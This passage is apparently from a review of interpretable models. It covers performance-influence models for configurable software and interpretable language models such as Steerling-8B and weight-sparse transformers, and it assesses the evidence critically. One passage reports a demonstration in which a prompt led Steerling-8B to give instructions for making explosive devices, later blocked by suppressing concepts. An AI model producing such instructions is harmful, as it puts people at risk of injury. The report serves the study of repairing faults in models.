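Reading the formulas can also reveal mistakes. With ConfigCrusher, Velez and colleagues found that one option of an image-processing program accepted values from 0 to 1, but the program behaved the same way for every value above 0. The documentation had led them to expect otherwise.

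### Assigning an option's influence to methods

Tracing fails if the analysis loses track of an option. *White-Box Performance-Influence Models* (Weber, Apel and Siegmund, 2021) reports trying ConfigCrusher on larger programs. It ran out of memory on H2 and found almost nothing on three others, because those three immediately store their options together in one data structure.

Their own approach uses a profiler, a tool that records how long each method takes, instead of tracing options. It runs the program in many configurations, then trains a decision tree for each method to predict the method's time from the options. If a tree predicts badly and its method takes up enough time to matter, a slower and more detailed profiler measures that method again. Across nine programs, the first round gave an error below 5% for 84.8% of the methods. Only 118 methods needed the second round, which failed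 for five of them.

This approach can handle options with many numeric values, whereas Comprex has to reduce each such option to two values, but it needs far more runs. The samples that covered pairs of options contained between 104 and 9,700 configurations per program, and Weber and colleagues measured each configuration five times.

In Catena, a program that hashes passwords for storage, a combination of two options had the strongest influence on running time. Only 12 of the 128 methods contributed to this influence, and those 12 accounted for more than two-thirds of the running time. An engineer who wants to know why the combination is slow can start with them. Because the researchers chose the settings themselves, confounding is much less of a concern than in a regression on observed system events.

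Weber and colleagues count these methods as the root cause of the combination's influence, which goes further than their evidence, because they did not alter any of the 12 methods to see whether the slowdown went away. A method can be slow because another part of the program calls it too often or gives it too much data. It can also be slow by design. Some of Catena's options are meant to control how much memory and time the scrambling takes, so a large influence is not evidence of a fault.

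Profilers can distort the result too. In Catena, the order of configurations from fastest to slowest was almost the same with and without the faster profiler (a rank correlation of 0.98). In the rendering program Sunflow, the correlation was 0.62 with the faster profiler and 0.38 with the detailed one. Sunflow's profiling overhead grew disproportionately with the number of samples, which is a configuration option, so some of that option's apparent influence may come from the profiler.

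### What developers need to find a cause

Accuracy figures cannot show whether models like these help developers. In *On Debugging the Performance of Configurable Software Systems*, Velez, Jamshidi and colleagues (2022) therefore watched 14 graduate students and five professional engineers try to explain why one configuration of Density Converter was so slow. The researchers had planted a bug in how the program handled one of its options. Participants could request the running time of any configuration and profiles of where the time went.

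None of the 19 participants finished within 50 minutes. All of them tried to identify which options caused the slowdown, and ten succeeded. Ten looked for the methods where options affected the running time, but none found one. After 25 minutes, the researchers told everyone the correct option and methods. The participants then tried to trace how the option's value travelled through the code and slowed those methods down, but nobody succeeded.

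Velez and colleagues built a tool called GLIMPS to provide these three kinds of information. In their example from Berkeley DB, the developer compares a normal configuration with a slow one:

- A performance-influence model of the whole program shows that the options "duplicates" and "transactions" together add 54.7 seconds.
- Models of individual methods show that 42.9 of those seconds come from one method, which inserts data.
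- A program slicer, which picks out the statements that connect one point in a program to another, highlights the code between the options and the slow method.

Five months later, eight of the original participants used GLIMPS to investigate a different planted bug in Density Converter, and all explained it correctly in less than 19 minutes. They may have remembered something about the program, and the new bug may have been easier, so the researchers ran another study with 12 new people and a harder bug in Berkeley DB that involved two options. All eight people who used GLIMPS explained it in less than 25 minutes. The other four used a simpler tool that gave running times and profiles, and none succeeded in an hour. If GLIMPS had made no difference, the chance that all four failures would be in the group without it would have been 1 in 495.

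This is better evidence for readable models than the user studies with census data or apartment prices, because the participants had a real slowdown to explain and could inspect the code. It does not show how much the formulas contributed, since GLIMPS also provided profiles and highlighted code. The participants had never worked on these programs as developers, and the researchers had planted all the bugs. The times also exclude building the models, which the researchers had done beforehand.

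### When an option's effect depends on the input

In both Comprex and GLIMPS, the formula describes a program doing one particular task. In *Input Sensitivity on the Performance of Configurable Systems*, Lesoil, Acher and colleagues (2021) tested whether such a formula still holds when the program receives different data. They ran eight programs with many configurations and inputs, and collected almost two million measurements. For the video compressor x264, they tried the same 201 configurations on 1,397 videos.

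One of x264's options, "mbtree", changed the bitrate, the amount of data per second of video, in opposite directions for different videos. The researchers sorted the videos into four groups that responded similarly and fitted linear formulas to each video:

| Type of video | Number of videos | Average coefficient of mbtree on bitrate |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as sports | 470 | +0.33 |
| Large, high-resolution | 219 | −0.68 |
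| Nearly still, such as lectures | 292 | −0.42 |
| Other | 416 | −0.11 |

The coefficient for mbtree averages about −0.12 over all the videos. An engineer who saw only this average would switch mbtree on to reduce the bitrate, but doing so would increase the bitrate for the action videos, which are a third of the total. The linear formulas fit less well than random forests, so the exact coefficients are uncertain. But the random forests also showed that the importance of options varied widely between videos. Another option had an importance of 0.83 for one video and 0.01 for a different one.

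The effects of options were mostly stable across inputs for the compiler gcc, the image processor ImageMagick and the compression tool xz. Even for x264, the influential options had stable effects on running time. On average across the programs, the best configuration for an input performed 1.38 times as well as one chosen for a different input.

Grouping similar inputs reduced the loss from reusing a configuration. For the PDF tool poppler, the average loss fell from 49% to 12% or less when both inputs came from the same group. An engineer investigating a slowdown should therefore build the model with the input that caused it, or at least with one that responds to the options similarly.

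### Whether simple models match opaque ones

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that for most problems with tabular data and noisy outcomes, a readable model need not be less accurate than an opaque one. An outcome is noisy if cases with identical inputs can turn out differently, as when only one of two similar patients dies. Many people assume that simplicity and accuracy conflict, a problem that Breiman, who named the Rashomon effect, called the "Occam dilemma". Rudin does not extend the argument to image recognition or language processing, where the input usually determines the right answer and large neural networks do best.

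The theory behind this comes from several papers by Rudin, Semenova and colleagues. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) set out the argument in steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of data to the next.
2. Complex models then do worse on new data, so analysts switch to a simpler type.
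3. Within the simpler type, a larger share of the possible models performs almost as well as the best one. This share is the Rashomon ratio.
4. With so many good models to choose from, an even simpler one is likely to be among them.

The last step works only if simple models can closely imitate complex ones. A GAM can fit a risk that falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line cannot. Rudin therefore counts GAMs and carefully optimised decision trees as simple, and thinks Breiman was judging simplicity by weaker models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests that if many different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, a simple and accurate model may well exist.

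Software timings do not fit this argument well, because they contain little noise. In the three programs where Weber and colleagues measured the noise, repeated runs of the same configuration varied by 4% or less. The algorithms did not perform equally well either. On Density Converter, linear regression had an error of 434.5% and the random forest 5.5%. Yet Comprex found a linear formula with an error of 9.4%, so there was a fairly accurate readable model that ordinary regression had missed. Rudin makes a similar point about decision trees. Breiman judged their accuracy using CART, a 1984 program that builds trees by rules of thumb, but newer programs can find better ones.

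Recent comparisons on other kinds of data are mixed. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) supports Rudin. (Target leakage means that some inputs give away the answer, which is different from leakage in a concept's score.) In one of its tests, an Explainable Boosting Machine scored 0.843, compared with 0.843 to 0.844 for boosted trees and neural networks. The Explainable Boosting Machine processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while one of the neural networks needed more than 19 minutes.

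Other results are less favourable. *TabTune* (2025) reports that tabular foundation models, neural networks pretrained for use on many different tables, were typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. In *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to have readable features beat the standard interpretable models on nearly all datasets tested. This suggests that the standard models failed to capture something in the data, but it does not suggest that accuracy requires an unreadable model.

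The choice of interpretable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 types of interpretable model on 216 datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting numbers. Methods that search for very small models took much longer to train. The study compared interpretable models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether they match opaque ones.

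According to the theory, a readable model is likely to exist when many different models fit the data equally well. This is a problem for diagnosis, because the data then cannot show which model describes the real mechanism. Rudin accepts this and recommends studying causes with methods that do not depend on any single model.

### A model of why machine-learning pipelines fail

*Model-Driven Root Cause Analysis for Trustworthy AI* (2025), from a software engineering group in Göttingen, shows how easily accuracy can be used in place of evidence about causes. The group wanted to explain why some machine-learning pipelines, the steps that turn data into a trained model, succeed and others fail. They trained decision trees on 270 datasets with 300 combinations of settings, for 81,000 runs in total. They then fitted an Explainable Boosting Machine that predicts a pipeline's accuracy from its settings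 and properties of its data, such as how much the classes overlap.

The model accounted for 90% of the variation in accuracy, and its predictions were off by 0.03 on average. The researchers call it faithful and argue that this close fit ensures its explanations reflect "genuine performance determinants". A close fit cannot ensure that, as the four queue formulas showed. The Göttingen comparison also uses a very weak baseline, which always predicts the average accuracy and so explains none of the variation.

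To check the explanations, the researchers examined five successful and five unsuccessful pipelines. The model attributed the successes mostly to well-separated and balanced classes, and the failures mainly to severe imbalance and harmful interactions. These explanations are plausible, but examining ten pipelines without changing them cannot confirm why they succeeded or failed.

The evidence is stronger for the settings than for the data. The researchers chose the settings and tried them on many datasets, so differences between datasets are unlikely to explain a setting's average effect. But they did not choose how balanced each dataset was, and severely imbalanced datasets may also be harder for other reasons. There are also only 270 datasets to compare for this question, however many times each was used. A better test would be to remove examples from one class in a single dataset to make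 it less balanced, then check whether accuracy falls as much as the model predicts.

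## Building interpretability into a language model

The text that a language model reads doesn't come with a list of named variables like a program's configuration options. Developers who want an interpretable language model therefore have to supply the names and train the model to use them. Guide Labs tried this with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the model in February, and the technical report by Madsen and colleagues followed in June. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable.

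Most of the evidence about Steerling-8B comes from its developer, Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the model. In June 2026, the company launched Clarity, a product that gives users access to it.

### How Steerling-8B uses named concepts

Madsen and colleagues first needed a list of concepts and a training text labelled with them. They built both with a system called Atlas:

1. A language model read 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents and tagged each one with words and phrases. This produced about 14 million different tags.
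2. A program grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". It dropped incoherent groups, had a language model name the others, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts.
3. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts and then labelled about 11 billion passages, which contain well over a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words).

Steerling-8B has a concept layer between its main network and its output. For each token, the main network produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Most language models compute the output directly from it. In Steerling-8B, the concept layer first splits it into three parts:

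hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts are the 33,732 on the list. The unknown concepts, about 100,000, have no names in advance and learn to represent what the known ones don't. The remainder is whatever neither set represents. The unknown concepts and the remainder work like the side channels in some concept bottleneck models.

Steerling-8B is also trained to fill in text in which a random share of the tokens is masked. This helps with diagnosis because an engineer can test a word's influence by masking it, which gives the model a kind of input it was trained on. Most language models are trained only to predict the next token from complete text, so a blank may change their output simply because it is unfamiliar.

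Madsen and colleagues measure a word's influence by moving in small steps from the mask to the word and adding up the estimated effects. They argue that training prepares the model for the states along this path. But training used only masks and real words, so it may not prepare the model for blends of the two.

### Five conditions for an explanation

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions:

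- Nativeness: the quantities in the explanation take part in computing the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts how much the output will change when someone alters one of these quantities, to within a stated error.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for alterations of this kind.
- Interpretation: the description of each quantity is accurate.
- Coverage: the named quantities account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest.

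Nativeness, agreement and validity make an explanation faithful to the model, but a concept affected by leakage can meet all three and still fail the interpretation condition.

### Taking an output score apart

Before choosing a token, the model gives every possible token a score. A concept's contribution to that score is its activation (how strongly it is present) multiplied by how much it promotes that token. If concept A has an activation of 0.7 and promotes a certain word by 3.0, it contributes 0.7 × 3.0 = 2.1. Suppose the scores for that word and a rival are made up as follows:

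| Part of the score | Chosen word | Rival word |
|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Concept B | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Unattributed | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Total after removing A | 1.9 | 2.7 |

The two concepts account for 2.8 of the chosen word's 4.0 points, so coverage is 70%. Agreement means removing A should leave a score of 1.9. The engineer can check this by setting A to zero and recomputing the output. The rival would then have the higher score, so A made the difference between the two words.

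The engineer has to hold the unattributed part at 1.2 during this test. If the program recalculated that part as the difference between the hidden state and the remaining concepts, it would rise to 3.3 and cancel the change. The prediction is also exact only for this one token. If the model picks a different word, it continues from different text, and its later concept activations may change.

The parts always add up to the total because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts don't account for. If A and B together contributed only 0.2 points, the sum would still be exact, but 3.8 points would be unattributed and coverage would be only 5%. An exact decomposition is therefore useful only if coverage is high.

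Madsen and colleagues report average coverage of about 88%, but this figure includes the unknown concepts and ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. Suppose the known concepts add 3 points to a score, the unknown concepts subtract 2 and the remainder adds 1. By their measure, coverage is (3 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 83%, although the concepts together supply only 1 of the 2 points in the final score.

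### Why a concept was active

If concept A led to a wrong word, the engineer will want to know why A was active. The decomposition does not show this, because A's activation comes from the main network, which is as opaque as any other language model's. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions do not make every neuron understandable. An engineer could mask the input words one at a time to see which activate A, but would still not know how the network gets from those words to the concept.

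The cause might also lie in the training data. Steerling-8B comes with a search tool that finds training passages similar to an output. A separate model has turned each passage into a list of 1,024 numbers. The tool converts Steerling-8B's hidden state into the same form and returns the passages with the closest numbers. When Madsen and colleagues searched for 1,000 passages already in the index, the right one was in the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works well, but the test did not measure whether the passages it finds influenced the output.

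Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), a demonstration on the company's website, describes the retrieved documents as having "shaped" the output. Madsen and colleagues are more careful, stating that the tool measures similarity, not causation.

To establish a cause, an engineer would have to retrain the model without the suspected passages. Suppose the model repeats a false claim about a drug, and the tool finds 50 passages that make the claim. The engineer could train several models without those passages and several others without 50 similar passages that don't make the claim. If only the first group stopped repeating the claim, the 50 passages were a cause. If both groups still repeated it, the passages might have had no influence, or the rest of the training data might contain enough copies of the claim to produce the same result.

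This test takes a lot of computation, since Steerling-8B's main training run used 320 graphics processors for about 21 days. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a passage without retraining, but Madsen and colleagues consider the calculation intractable for a model this large. One could instead plant an invented claim in a small model's training data and check whether the tool finds the planted passages. This would take less computation, but the result might not hold for a larger model.

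### How accurate the concept names are

Madsen and colleagues tested the concept names on people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw the words most characteristic of the passages labelled with that concept, but not the label itself. The annotators found a recognisable concept 55% of the time and judged the words incoherent or noisy 17% of the time. The other cases were borderline.

Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names written by other people scored 3.50. Names borrowed from related concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

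The names therefore describe the labelled passages fairly well, but the study did not test what activates each concept inside Steerling-8B. For a sample of concepts, a language model also compared each name with the words that the concept promotes in Steerling-8B's output, and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5. This is more direct evidence about the model, but a concept could promote the right words and still respond to the wrong input, just as the wing score responded to the sky.

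Steerling-8B's concept loss, which measures how well it detects concepts, is 0.002, where 0 is perfect. This figure is hard to interpret because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. In one test, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. If that is typical, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8/33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002.

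### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. With the same list of concepts, it would make up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but less than 1% of the largest models, because the main network grows faster than the concept layer.

To test whether the layer makes models less capable, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, using amounts of computation that varied about a thousandfold. The layer changes the exponents of their fitted curves, so its effect on the loss varies with scale. For models trained with masks, ten times as much computation reduced the fitted loss by about 11% without the layer and 15% with it. They nevertheless call the change a fixed offset and conclude that interpretability reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale.

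If these trends continued, models with the layer would eventually overtake those without it. The trends more likely arose because the layer took up most of the smallest models' parameters and so handicapped them, as Madsen and colleagues also suggest. The results are good evidence that the layer's performance penalty doesn't grow over the range they tested, but weaker evidence of its exact size in a large model.

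The full-size model, Steerling-8B, averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% lower in relative terms than the 57.8% average of six models from other developers. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation and different training data. Steerling-8B did better than LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but worse than the other four. The gap was wider after training to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, 26% lower in relative terms than the 45.4% average of five comparable models.

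### Attempts to repair faults

In its demonstration, Guide Labs describes a prompt that led Steerling-8B to give instructions for making explosive devices. The company identifies the concepts behind the output and suppresses them while the model is running. This can prevent the harmful output, but it doesn't change whatever in the network or training data activated those concepts.

Suppressing a concept can also have side effects. Some concepts lower the scores of certain words, so subtracting those concepts raises the scores. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept about academic and commercial publishing, the model became more likely to produce unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They solved this by subtracting only the concept's positive contributions.

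The researchers also tried to make the model write about a chosen concept by adding that concept to its hidden states, a method called steering. At first, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly they were added. Training had not included such changes, so steering did not meet the validity condition. The researchers then included steering in four short periods of a later training stage. A language model rated the resulting text for 72 concepts, scoring the presence of the concept and the quality of the text from 0 to 2 each. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either one is low.

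| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering before the later training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after the later training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The later training improved steering, but steering's combined score was still no better than the score from describing the concept in the original model's prompt. Steering made the concept more prominent, while prompting produced better text.

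An outside test found no benefit from steering. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Steerling-8B to identify patients who needed urgent care. In cases written by a physician, it detected 47 of 132 hazards and missed 85. They then changed the activations of the 20 concepts that best distinguished the detected hazards from the missed ones. The table compares this with suppressing random concepts:

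| Change | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Detected hazards now missed (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing the 20 hazard concepts | 17 | 25 |
| Raising them to a level typical of strong detections | 19 | 24 |
| Suppressing random concepts | 26 | 29 |

The hazard concepts did no better than random ones, so Basu and colleagues conclude that the corrections came from disturbing the model in general. They found that 99.92% of the concept activations were below 0.01, and suggest that the known concepts have little influence on the output. This could be consistent with Guide Labs' coverage of 88% if the unknown concepts supply most of that coverage.

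The test is weak evidence against concept-based repair in general, because Steerling-8B could barely do the task to begin with. It flagged 36% of the hazards in the physician's cases, but also 24% of the harmless cases. In real patient messages, it flagged a third of both the hazards and the harmless cases. If it had flagged a random 36% of the hazards on each attempt, the second attempt would have corrected about 30 misses and created about 30 new ones, close to the result for random concepts. Basu and colleagues also replaced the concept activations directly, whereas Guide Labs' steering method adds the concept to the hidden states in several layers. A fairer test would use a task the model usually gets right.

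The best-supported diagnosis in the technical report did not use the concept layer. Halfway through the main training run, Steerling-8B's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, began to fall. Madsen and colleagues noticed that the decline had started when about half the tokens were hidden, or masked, a share that later rose to 80%. They then continued training the final version of the model in two ways. With a mixture of light and heavy masking, its MMLU score rose from 29.8% to 41.6%. With masking centred on 80%, it fell to 28.0%. This experiment is much stronger evidence that heavy masking caused the decline than the overlap in timing.

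### Language models with mostly zero weights

Steerling-8B makes only the last step of its computation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the earlier steps of a model's computation readable too. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights (the strengths of the connections between parts of the network) to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

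Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program then searched the model for the smallest circuit, or group of connected parts, that still performed well when every other part was frozen at its average value.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head, which copies information between tokens, then carries the type of mark forward to the end of the text.

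Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by deletion. When they froze everything outside a circuit, performance on the task stayed largely intact, so the circuit was sufficient. Freezing only the circuit made performance much worse, so it was also necessary. For the same task performance, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

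One circuit also allowed them to predict a fault. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model recognises such nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Suppose it adds a second closing bracket whenever the average is above 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
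| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | Yes |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 | Yes |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1 | No |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 2 | No |

The real model made both kinds of mistake, so this account of the circuit passed a test that could have refuted it. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

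Even a circuit that passes both deletion tests may not show how the full model works. The search can select any small set of parts that can do the task, and freezing the rest of the network may change how those parts behave. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that freezing parts at their average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

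In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one weight at a time, so they did not have to choose tasks in advance. They deleted a weight and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, such as "near verbs of speech", and tested the rule on new text.

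Suppose deleting a weight raises the model's error by 0.010, and the proposed rule is that the weight matters near verbs of speech. Restoring the weight only near those verbs reduces the increase to 0.002, so the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.009, or 10% of the effect. This rule would pass Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test, which required at least 75% where the rule applies and at most 25% elsewhere. In repeated tests, about 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helped, but most of the non-zero weights still had no reliable short description. A passing rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

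Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. Interpreting a circuit by hand also took a researcher about a day, even though the three circuits they interpreted were among the simplest.

Gao and colleagues therefore tried to explain an ordinary model by training a sparse one alongside it, with connections that translate between the two models' internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second task gave a weaker result, and they describe this work as preliminary.

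A language model may not always need special training to be interpretable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that they could describe an ordinary model's computations about as compactly using its neurons as using features extracted with a separate tool. They used this finding to trace circuits directly through the neurons. An engineer could apply such a method to a model already in use, without training a sparse replacement.
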